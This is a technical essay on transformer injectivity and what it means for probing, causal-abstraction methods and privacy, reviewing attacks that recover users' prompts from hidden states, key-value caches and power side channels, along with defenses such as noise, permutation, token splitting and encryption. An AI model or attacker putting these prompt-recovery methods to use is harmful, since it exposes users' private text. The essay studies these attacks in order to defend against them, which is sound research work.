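Badger argues that predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training does little to make a model store the rest. He tested this by comparing small transformers on 512-token texts. A decoder recovered 5.0% of tokens from a model trained to predict the next token and 33.5% from an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its input from a single vector.

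In the same experiment, the decoder recovered 4.7% from an untrained transformer. That model's last-token state almost surely determines the whole prompt, so low decoder accuracy can't show that the information is absent, either in this model or in the trained one.

Badger largely accepts this distinction. He notes that practically every language model gives different outputs for different texts in a finite dataset, so he counts a model as invertible only if someone can find a working decoder within about 24 hours of computation on an H100 graphics processor. This measures something close to usable information, with V limited to the decoders someone could find in that time. Injectivity does not contradict his result, though "contain" is a misleading word for it.

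The distinction matters for systems that replace a long text with a few vectors to save computation, because information in those vectors helps only if the model reading them can use it. Badger built such a system, with one vector for each block of 256 tokens, and tested how well it could copy earlier text. After training only on next-token prediction, it copied 43.7% of tokens correctly, hardly more than the 43.2% it got right when predicting ordinary text. Training it on both prediction and copying raised its copying accuracy to 86.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary text fell only slightly, to 42.1%.

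## What follows for probing and for causal explanations of models?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech. Researchers often conclude that the model represents the property if the probe does well on new text, and that it doesn't if the probe does badly. Injectivity undermines both conclusions, because a powerful enough probe could recover any property of the prompt from an injective model's states, whether or not the model uses that property.

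### When a probe fails

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing. This is correct for any property that the prompt determines, as long as the theorem applies and rounding hasn't given different prompts the same state.

The claim doesn't cover everything people probe for. Because attention is causal, you can't tell for certain from the state at "cat" in "The cat sat" that "sat" comes next. Many interesting properties also depend on facts outside the prompt. If someone writes "I am 34 years old", neither the prompt nor the state determines whether this is true.

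Nikolaou and colleagues also say that injectivity gives probing a sound foundation. But a model with random weights is almost surely injective too, so we can't use injectivity to determine what a model has learned.

### The parity of the commas

Suppose we want to know whether a model represents the parity of the number of commas in its prompt (even or odd). An unrestricted probe can recover the prompt from the last-token state, then count the commas and compute the parity itself. Such a probe exists in principle for every layer of every injective model, trained or not.

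A much simpler probe can also do part of the computation itself. Suppose one entry of the state equals the number of commas n, and nothing else in the state depends on the commas. A linear probe for the parity of n can only set a threshold on n. If n is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9, the best threshold is right 60% of the time. A probe that computes cos(πn) is always right, because the result is 1 for even n and −1 for odd n. However, this probe computes the parity from the count that the model stored.

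Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made the general argument five years before the injectivity theorem. They studied BERT, a Google model whose attention runs in both directions, and assumed that it never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions. Let S be the sentence, R its hidden states and T the property. Processing can't add information, so R can't contain more information about T than S does. But if no two sentences share the same states, we can also compute S from R, so R can't contain less. Therefore

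I(T; R) = I(T; S)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the model, so a perfect probe measures how well a sentence determines the property, which is a fact about language.

Pimentel and colleagues justified their assumption by noting that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. That isn't enough, because a model's shared parameters could force different sentences to share a vector. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem supplies the missing proof for decoder-only models, under its own assumptions, but it doesn't cover BERT.

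Pimentel and colleagues also tried to measure this information, using multilingual BERT and eleven languages. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. For comparison, they used fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, identifying a word's part of speech takes 3.61 bits of information. The probes extracted 3.38 bits from BERT and 3.22 from fastText. In Turkish, they extracted 2.67 bits from BERT and 2.80 from fastText.

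The Turkish result can't reflect the true amounts of information. Under Pimentel and colleagues' assumption, BERT's vector determines the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so BERT's vector must contain at least as much information as the fastText vector. Even the best of 50 probes partly measured how easy the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying this ease of extraction, and usable information is one way to define it.

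### Simpler probes and control tasks

One response is to use only simple probes, usually linear ones. Each part of a transformer layer starts by normalizing the state and multiplying it by matrices, so later layers can easily use whatever a linear probe can read. In the example above, a linear probe would show that the model makes the count available but not the parity.

Pimentel and colleagues correctly object that a weaker probe gives a worse estimate of the total information. But if we already know that the total equals the information in the sentence, we have little reason to estimate it from the states.

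Another response is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. They gave each word a random label, so that "cat" might always be 4 and "sat" always 9, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. If a probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, it may have memorized each word's label. Testing on new sentences wouldn't reveal this, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

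Pimentel and colleagues reply that learning a language involves a lot of memorization, so it's odd to prefer probes that are bad at it. Control tasks also don't rule out a probe that has learned a general rule. A probe that counts commas would do well at predicting whether their number is odd or even and badly on random labels. It would therefore have high selectivity, even if the model never computes parity. To find out whether the model uses a property, we have to change the state and see whether the model's output changes.

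### Swapping states

Causal abstraction makes this kind of test precise. A researcher proposes an algorithm the network might use, matches each of the algorithm's variables to part of a hidden state, and checks whether changing that part affects the network as the algorithm predicts.

For example, a network receives four coloured shapes. It has to say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: either both pairs match in colour or neither does. The proposed algorithm has one variable for each pair:

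| Input | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, red, blue, green | same | different | no |
| red, blue, green, green | different | same | no |
| First input, with the first variable from the second input | different | different | yes |

To test the algorithm, we run the network on both inputs, copy the part of the state matched to the first variable from the second run into the first run, and let the first run finish. The network should now answer "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

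A variable is often spread over many entries of the state, so researchers apply an alignment map, a reversible function that gives the state new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back into a state. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on this same-or-different task. Earlier work had failed to match the algorithm's variables to groups of individual units, but succeeded after rotating the coordinates.

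The result depends on which maps we allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches, then the final answer directly from all four inputs. It has no variable for the second pair, but that pair matches exactly when the circuit's two values agree. A reversible map can therefore replace the final answer with whether the two values agree. In the new coordinates, the circuit appears to have a variable for each pair.

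### Matching a network to any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that without limits on the map, a network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task it solves. They assume that:

- there are at most countably many inputs;
- the network is injective at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it;
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer;
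- the network solves the task.

Suppose a model correctly reports whether its prompt has an even number of commas. The proposed algorithm finds whether each half of the prompt has an even number of commas, then combines the two results. The proof constructs a map for this algorithm as follows.

First, the map gives new coordinates to every state that a prompt can produce, chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the prompt. This is possible because there are more real numbers than prompts. It also requires injectivity, because if two prompts whose first halves differ in parity had the same state, no map could recover the parity from it. Since different prompts have different states, any coordinate can stand for any variable.

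We take a prompt with one comma in its first half and two in its second, and replace its first-half coordinate with that of a prompt whose first half has no commas. The new combination mixes coordinates from two prompts, so no actual prompt produces it, and we can choose which state the map converts it into. Both halves now have an even number of commas according to the algorithm, so the answer should be "even", and we choose any unused state that makes the model give that answer. Infinitely many such states exist, so each mixed combination can have its own, which keeps the map reversible.

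Every swap now gives the algorithm's answer, but only because we used the algorithm to choose the states. We could do the same for a rival algorithm that counts all the commas and divides by two. Both would match perfectly, so we can't tell from the match which one the model uses, if either.

Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem supports the injectivity assumption for trained transformers. It covers only states that prompts produce, which is enough if all the algorithm's intermediate variables are in one layer. If the variables are in several layers, the proof that relies on this assumption also needs later layers to keep the artificial states created by earlier swaps distinct. So injectivity, which Nikolaou and colleagues present as a sound foundation for causal analysis, also helps to show that causal analysis is uninformative when any map is allowed.

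### Experiments with trained maps

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore used gradient descent to train maps that would make the network give the algorithm's answers after swaps. They compared linear maps with non-linear ones built from reversible neural networks.

In a small network trained on the same-or-different task, the linear maps' accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, but the non-linear maps' accuracy stayed near 100% at every layer. In untrained networks, the most complex maps were more than 80% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing.

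However, no map got much above 50% accuracy for an algorithm whose only variable was a copy of the first input. Sutter and colleagues found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs, so a collision probably wasn't the cause. When they trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% on those examples, but with the full training set it didn't get above 55% even on the examples it had trained on. A map of this size apparently could memorize a small set of swaps but couldn't represent the complicated function that the proof requires.

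They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences like "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Anna". The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. Only the two largest of the four models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes.

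The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. Their success suggests that the map itself had learned to do the task and to produce states that made the model output the right name. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect only at the end of training.

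The clearest comparison uses networks whose algorithm is known. For any three conditions, "(a and b) or (b and c)" is equivalent to "b and (a or c)", so there are two ways to compute the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to store the intermediate variables of one version in their second layer, then tested both versions there:

| Variables stored | Map | Accuracy for "a and b", "b and c" | Accuracy for "b", "a or c" |
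|---|---|---|---|
| "a and b", "b and c" | Linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| "b", "a or c" | Linear | about 65% | about 100% |
| Either pair | Non-linear | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Only the linear maps identified the right algorithm, and they did so in both cases. However, the test favours linear maps, because the training put each variable in its own group of units.

### Does restricting the map solve the problem?

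Most researchers already use linear maps. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, but small recurrent networks do encode some variables this way. Some of these networks store a symbol as the direction of a vector and its place in the sequence as the vector's length. A linear map could miss a variable like this.

Linear maps may also learn part of the task themselves, since Sutter and colleagues found that these maps were sometimes more accurate on the task than the model was. They lean towards linear maps but say they can't formally justify the preference.

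Another option is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested with new names, they found no non-linear map that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one was fairly accurate.

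This shows that the map for the untrained model relied on particular names. It's weaker evidence that the trained model uses the algorithm. An untrained model gives each name an unrelated random embedding, so a map has no basis for generalizing to new names. Training may give names something in common, which a map could use to compute the answer even if the model doesn't use the proposed variable.

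Geiger and colleagues argue that we should choose maps based on what we want an explanation to do, and especially on whether it helps us predict behaviour in new situations. By that standard, a map that we must retrain for every new set of names explains very little.

### What probes, swaps and decoders can still show

Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. In an injective model, the last-token state meets the first condition for every property of the prompt, so whether it represents a given property depends on the other two.

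The third condition suggests a useful test, which is to check what a probe outputs when the model makes mistakes. Suppose a prompt has five commas and the model answers that the number is even. A probe that recovers the prompt and counts the commas will output "odd", while one that reads the parity the model used for its answer should output "even". A middle layer is preferable for this test because the final state always determines the answer.

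A linear probe can show that a property is easy to read from a layer on the kind of text tested. If the same probe does much worse on an untrained copy of the model, training probably made the property easier to read. Neither result shows that later layers use the property.

If replacing one component of a model's state reliably changes its answer from "odd" to "even", that component can affect the answer, which is evidence that the model uses it. The case that the model implements a particular algorithm is stronger if the map between the model's states and the algorithm's variables is simple, works on new inputs and fits that algorithm better than its rivals.

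A swap can also create a state unlike any that the model normally produces. If the natural states are (0, 0) and (1, 1), swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that swapping coordinates avoids unnatural states only if the natural states fill a box aligned with the axes. Sutter and colleagues' proof depends on such states, so it makes sense to check how far swapped states are from natural ones.

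Text decoders, such as those that Zhao and colleagues trained on last-token states, are very powerful probes. If a decoder describes a state as "a list with an even number of commas", it may have recovered part of the list and counted the commas itself. One check is to give a similar decoder the prompt instead of the state. If that decoder writes the same description, the description may be accurate, but it isn't evidence of what the model computed. As with other probes, the decoder's output would be more informative if it reflected the model's mistakes.

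### Exact recovery as a check in auditing

Nikolaou and colleagues suggest using SipIt as a baseline for interpretability and auditing. Suppose an auditor's probe for detecting prompts that mention a password misses 30 out of 100. If SipIt recovers all 100 prompts from the same layer, the layer's states contained the necessary information, and the auditor should look for a better probe.

This comparison is fair only if the probe also has access to the states at every position. Many probes use only the last-token state, and no efficient algorithm recovers the exact prompt from that. An auditor who already has the prompts can run a simpler check by removing the password, rerunning the model and seeing whether the last-token state changes by more than rounding error. If it does, the auditor can tell the two prompts apart from that state without SipIt.

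Exact recovery is more useful when the auditor has stored states but can't trust the record of the prompts. With the right weights and the states at every position, SipIt could reveal an instruction that someone left out of the record. It could also reveal that someone had added a vector to the states to steer the model, because the altered states would generally no longer match any prompt, and SipIt would find no token whose state matched within a small tolerance. But different weights or a different number format could also prevent a match, so the auditor would have to rule those out first.

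Even perfect recovery shows the auditor only what prompt the model received. SipIt should work just as well on an untrained model, so its success can't show which parts of the prompt influenced the answer, or whether the model followed a hidden instruction that SipIt recovered.

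## What follows for privacy and data protection?

Anyone who has a model's weights and one layer's hidden states at every position can usually recover the prompt exactly. The states, and data computed from them, therefore need as much protection as the text. Services normally encrypt messages between the user and the company, but Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *Shadow in the Cache* that services almost never encrypt the data the model computes from those messages when they store or move it.

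### Where hidden states leave the user's control

Some models are too large for one computer, so operators split the layers across several machines. In Petals, an open system of this kind, each participant can host a few layers. The user's computer runs the first layers and sends the resulting states, one per token, to the next participant.

Another exposure comes from the key-value cache. Each attention step needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Recomputing them for each new token would be slow, so the software stores them for both the prompt and the model's answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes about 130 kilobytes per token at 16 bits. A 1,000-token prompt needs about 130 megabytes, although its text fits into a few kilobytes. Operators move these large caches between machines and into cheaper storage. Even services that run the model in protected hardware may keep the cache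 outside it.

Researchers and companies may also save hidden states, for example to train probes or to check a model's behaviour later.

| Setting | What an observer may get | What else exact recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| Inference split between machines | One layer's states at every position | The weights of the earlier layers |
| Key-value cache | Keys and values at every position | The weights up to one cached layer |
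| Saved activations | Whatever someone chose to save | The weights, and one layer's states at every position |

The weights are often easy to get, since anyone can download an open model's weights and the provider of a closed model already has them. Someone who doesn't know which layer the states come from can try each layer in turn on the first token. An archive is more likely to lack the states for earlier tokens. If it contains only last-token states, no known efficient method recovers the prompts reliably, though a trained decoder could still reveal their topics and some of their words.

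### Recovering prompts from a key-value cache

The model computes a token's key and value by multiplying its normalized hidden state by two matrices. Luo, Shao and colleagues tried to reverse this multiplication in the first layer, where the hidden state is the token's embedding. This worked perfectly for LLaMA-7B, whose keys have as many entries as its hidden states, but failed for Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries while its keys and values have only 1,024 each.

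The attack also worked for Llama-3.2-1B. The proposed explanation is that this model's keys are large relative to its hidden states, but the ratio is one quarter in both this model and Llama-3.1-8B, so something else must explain the difference in results.

The stronger attack applies vocabulary matching to the cache, comparing each candidate token's keys and values with the stored ones, and needs only one layer. The basic version accepts a token if its distance is at least three standard deviations below the average in a batch of 256 candidates. About 0.13% of wrong tokens pass this test by chance. If the right token is ranked 64th, the chance that none of the 63 wrong ones passes first is about 92%. The chance of avoiding such an error for 20 such tokens in a row is less than 20%.

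An attacker can set a better threshold by running the model on known texts and measuring the distances. With this calibration, Luo, Shao and colleagues recovered nearly all the text of 1,000 real chat inputs. They measured the result with ROUGE-L, which is 1 if two texts have the same words in the same order:

| Model attacked | Attacker's weights | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
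| Llama-3.1-8B | The same model | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | The original model | 0.868 | 0.122 | 0.479 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B | 0.052 | 0.017 | 0.024 |

The paper describes the attack on the fine-tuned model as highly effective, but it is highly effective only at the first layer. The paper also presents the last row as a failure across architectures, but the two models have almost the same architecture, so the failure more likely comes from their separately trained weights.

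Someone with the cache for all layers can also get the model itself to repeat the prompt. Luo, Shao and colleagues loaded a stolen cache and added the instruction "Repeat the previous content". The average ROUGE-L score was 0.42, so the attack revealed much of the content but seldom the exact text. It can still work after software has deleted some cache entries to save memory, whereas those deletions would disrupt a token-by-token search.

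Sharing a cache between users creates a risk even if nobody can read the cache. When two prompts begin with the same text, a service can reuse the stored keys and values, which affects how it schedules requests. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack that used the order of the service's responses to reconstruct other users' prompts.

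Luo, Shao and colleagues consider such attacks impractical where software stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, because an attacker would have to guess a whole block at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ possible blocks. But if the attacker knows the wording of a standard form and is missing only one name, there may be few possibilities to try.

### Reading states without the weights

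Withholding the weights doesn't prevent recovery if the attacker can send prompts of their own. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) studies a participant in a system like Petals who receives other users' states but doesn't know the weights of the layers that produced them. This participant can send known texts through the system, collect the resulting states and train a classifier to predict each token from the state at its position.

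The recovery method works because a token's hidden state depends mostly on that token. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2, replacing "dog" with "cat" in "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" changed the first layer's output at that word much more than at later positions.

The classifier has to see examples of a token before it can recognize it. After training on Wikipedia text, it identified 98% of tokens in other Wikipedia text at layer 32 of GPT-2, but only 61% in a set of questions, where about a quarter of the tokens were new to it. Luo, Yu and Xiao therefore added random sequences ending in each missing token. They then tested the classifier on prompts containing names, dates and other personal details:

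| Model | After the first layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 97.4% | 84.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.2, 1.2 billion parameters | 92.1% | 89.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-2, 812 million parameters | 92.6% | 91.4% | 83.9% |

Their summary gives accuracies above 90%, which overstates the results for the final layers in this test. Such accuracies also fall short of exact recovery. If errors were independent, 92% accuracy per token would give a fully correct 20-token prompt only about one time in five. But a reader could still understand most of these prompts, and an error in one token hardly affects the rest.

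The attack also worked on BERT, which doesn't use causal attention, so neither SipIt nor vocabulary matching could search it from left to right.

Limiting the number of queries helps more. With about one example of each token and no text of their own, Luo, Yu and Xiao still recovered over half of the tokens from early layers, but far fewer from later ones. In GPT-2, choosing the nearest example correctly identified 77% of tokens at layer 2 and 11% at layer 30.

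### What a recurrent state reveals

Some newer models replace part of their attention with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size state and updates it with each token, instead of storing a key and a value for every token. The injectivity theorem doesn't cover these layers. Recovering a prompt from only the latest recurrent state is similar to recovering it from the last-token state, because both states mix information about many tokens.

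Fu and colleagues tested whether classifiers could recover private facts, rather than the exact text, from such a state. They gave Qwen3.5-2B invented histories containing facts and instructions. They then trained the classifiers on 8,192 of the state's 4.7 million entries, each reduced to a whole number from 0 to 8. In two runs, the classifiers picked the right private condition out of four for 84% and 89% of new people. They identified a secret word, also out of four, for only 43% and 34%.

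Information about a person's private condition became harder to detect after the conversation changed subject, but it was not lost. After 24 turns on public topics, a classifier trained on the initial states still identified the condition for 42% of people, compared with 21% when the condition had been replaced.

In another test, Fu and colleagues predicted the ages of 300 synthetic authors from the states their comments produced. The average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age.

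They could also estimate an author's age without reading the state. They tested this on a mixture-of-experts model, where the private history affected which parts of the network the router selected during later public requests. This changed the running time, which they inferred from the power use of a shared graphics processor. In a controlled test with 60 authors, the average error was 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the median age every time. The error was 9.6 years in a more realistic setup, where an ordinary account sent the requests and read the power use itself. The method needs repeated requests and calibration, and it took over five minutes per author in the controlled test.

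### Adding noise

SipIt's robustness theorem guarantees recovery if the noise is less than half the gap between candidates. A defender therefore has to add at least this much noise, but even random noise well above the limit may not prevent recovery.

Suppose that the attacker chooses the nearest candidate, and that a wrong candidate's state is at distance Δ from the right one. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each entry makes the wrong candidate nearer with probability

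P(Z > Δ / 2σ)

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. Only the part of the noise that points towards the wrong candidate counts. With Δ = 1, σ = 0.1 and 4,096 entries, the noise has a length of about 6.4, nearly 13 times half the gap. But the probability is only about 3 in 10 million. Even if 128,000 wrong candidates were all at this distance, the chance that any of them was nearer would be below 4%.

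Thomas and colleagues tested noise and other changes on Gemma-2-2B. They added noise to the input embeddings, inserted a random vector before the prompt, or rounded the model's weights. They also tried each change after permuting the states, which means shuffling the entries within each state and the order of the states. The middle columns show the highest ROUGE-L score at any layer tested:

| Change | Not permuted | Permuted | Benchmark score, relative to original |
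|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random vector | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

Scores slightly above 100% are within the benchmark's normal variation. The larger amount of noise made the model almost useless but still left most of the text recoverable from unpermuted states.

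Luo, Shao and colleagues found a similar problem when they added noise to the key-value cache. They used differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, roughly to a factor of e^ε. Meaningful guarantees usually need an ε of about 10 or less. They set ε to 100 million because the extra noise required at 10 million reduced accuracy almost to zero. Even at 100 million, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 66.8% to 28.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In Llama-3.2-1B, the calibrated attack still achieved ROUGE-L scores of at least 0.966.

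### Permuting the states

If a state is protected only by permuting its entries, an attacker can compare it with a candidate's state by sorting both. For example, if the observed state is (0.9, −0.2, 0.3) and the candidate's is (0.3, 0.9, −0.2), both become (−0.2, 0.3, 0.9) when sorted, so they match. The attacker doesn't have to find the right order among the about 10^13,020 that are possible for a state with 4,096 entries.

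Shuffling the order of the states does little to protect the prompt either. Only one state depends on a single token, so the attacker can compute the state for each one-token prompt until one matches a state in the shuffled set. They then try each possible second token after the first until another state matches, and continue in the same way.

With both kinds of shuffling, Thomas and colleagues recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of prompts exactly, depending on the model and layer. Their attack broke three proposed systems. One of them, *PermLLM* (2024), took three seconds per token with the six-billion-parameter model ChatGLM-6B. Its designers called the privacy loss negligible but acknowledged relying on a non-standard security assumption.

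Combining permutation with a little noise worked much better in the table above. Sorting discards the order of a state's values, which probably leaves much smaller gaps between candidates. Thomas and colleagues warn that an improved attack might still succeed. They haven't broken schemes that shuffle entries freely between states.

### Splitting the tokens between parties

Exact recovery needs the states at every position, so another defense is to give each party only some of them. In *Cascade*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) propose a system that divides the tokens among several parties. It lacks the formal guarantees of cryptographic methods but is orders of magnitude faster. They report that it resists a generalized form of vocabulary matching and attacks that train a decoder.

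The protection should depend on how many consecutive tokens a party is missing. If a language model narrows each position to 100 plausible tokens, a party missing three in a row would have to test about 100 million combinations of those three and the following token to match the next state it holds. With one missing token, it would have to test only 10,000. Parties that pooled their states would have every position again. Luo, Yu and Xiao's classifier would be a useful further test because it reads each state separately.

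### Transforming the weights and the prompt together

In *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the user changes the model as well as the prompt. The user secretly renumbers the vocabulary, reorders the model's embedding and output tables to match, and sends the altered model to the server. If the renumbering replaces a with c, b with a, and c with b, the prompt "b a b" reaches the server as "a c a". The server runs the altered model and returns an answer in the same code, which the user decodes.

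This makes injectivity harmless. The server could use SipIt to recover "a c a" exactly, but it already has that sequence and still wouldn't have the code. The user also adds noise to the weights and multiplies them by secret matrices, to stop the server from working out the code by comparing the altered tables with the original ones.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 0 to 3.5%, speed was about the same as without protection, and the attacks they tried recovered less than 5% of tokens. They report that several earlier methods reduced accuracy by more than 30% and still let attackers recover over half of the tokens.

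A fixed code is vulnerable to frequency analysis, because the most frequent code number probably stands for a common word or a comma. Lin and colleagues' threat model includes attacks that use token frequencies, but the risk should grow as a user sends more text with the same code. The user also needs access to the original weights, and each secret code requires its own copy of the model on the server. For a model with 671 billion parameters, this is practical for a large company but not for an individual.

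### Encryption

Encrypting a stored cache protects it from anyone without the key, but the operator still has to decrypt it to use it. Luo, Shao and colleagues measured 3.0 seconds per gigabyte for AES, a standard encryption method, compared with 3.4 seconds to compute the cache. Their figure for AES is probably too high, because they used a simple implementation, and ordinary processors with built-in AES instructions can encrypt more than a gigabyte per second on one core.

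An alternative, KV-Cloak, hides blocks of the key-value cache with secret matrices and shuffles the tokens within each block in a new random order every time. Attention still works because the keys already contain position information. In tests, KV-Cloak took 0.015 seconds per gigabyte and didn't reduce accuracy, and the attacks recovered almost nothing.

The smallest blocks, of 16 tokens, may be less secure than they claim. They estimate that an attacker who can choose prompts would need about (b²d + bd²) · b! steps to find the secret matrices, where b is the block size and d is the number of entries per key in one attention head. For b = 16 and d = 128, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ steps, which one A100 graphics processor could perform in about four days at peak speed. The estimate leaves out constant factors, but this is a low number of steps for a security system. Blocks of 32 tokens would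 increase the number of possible token orders within a block from about 10¹³ to 10³⁵.

Protected hardware can keep data encrypted outside the processor while the model runs. Lin and colleagues cite a system that does this and reduces throughput by less than 20% for models with 13 to 175 billion parameters. This approach requires suitable processors, and the cache has to stay within the protection. Cryptographic methods can also compute on data that the server never decrypts, but they are far slower. One such system they cite takes about eight minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B.

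### Are hidden states personal data?

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that hidden states are "the prompt in disguise", and that storing or transmitting them should carry the same data-protection obligations as handling the text. Under European Union law, whether those obligations apply depends on whether the states are personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a 2024 paper that a model's weights aren't personal data, because training turns texts into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues correctly note that this argument concerns training data, not the states that a model computes from a user's prompt. The two positions are compatible, and the commissioner also accepts that people can have rights over the input and output of an AI system.

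The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a more cautious view of weights in Opinion 28/2024. It said a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of obtaining that data from it is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The opinion doesn't address hidden states, but it would be hard for an open model's per-position states to pass the same test, because Thomas and colleagues recovered a 50-token text from such states in about two minutes.

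Nikolaou and colleagues' claim is strongest when a provider has the weights, the states at every position and a record of whose prompt it was. Compressing a letter doesn't change whose letter it is, and storing a prompt as hidden states is similar if the provider can convert them back to text. A company that deletes a chat but keeps its key-value cache can still recover the text.

However, the claim that this applies to any system is too broad. Many prompts, such as "What is the capital of France?", contain no personal data, though a record of who asked may make them personal. Someone with only a last-token state, or with encrypted states and no key, may also have no practical way to recover the text. Injectivity guarantees that the state determines the prompt, but not that the holder can compute the prompt from it.

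The EU Court of Justice considered a similar difference between holders in EDPS v SRB in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes instead of names, and only the agency could link the codes to people. The Court ruled that such data aren't necessarily personal data for every holder, because some holders may have no reasonable means of identifying the people. But the agency's duty to tell people who would receive their data still depended on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the data.

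Whether hidden states are personal data for someone who holds them depends on whether the holder can recover the text and whether they can tell whom it is about. A participant in a system like Petals might recover "I am 34 and have diabetes" exactly without being able to identify the user. The states might then not be personal data for that participant. They could still be personal data for the company that sent them if it knows the user, and the company might have to tell the user who receives them. If the prompt included a name and address, the participant could identify the user too.

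Exact recovery is also too strict a test for personal data, so a company can't conclude that states are anonymous just because SipIt fails on them. If a decoder reveals that a known customer asked about a cancer treatment, that is information about the customer even if every word of the reconstruction is wrong. The same is true of an age inferred from a recurrent state.

Treating states as personal data affects how a company handles deletion requests. To remove a token from a cache, the company has to delete that token's keys and values and also delete or recompute every later entry, because those entries depend on the token. A recurrent state has no separate entry for each token. Fu and colleagues recommend clearing or recomputing the state at the end of each session.
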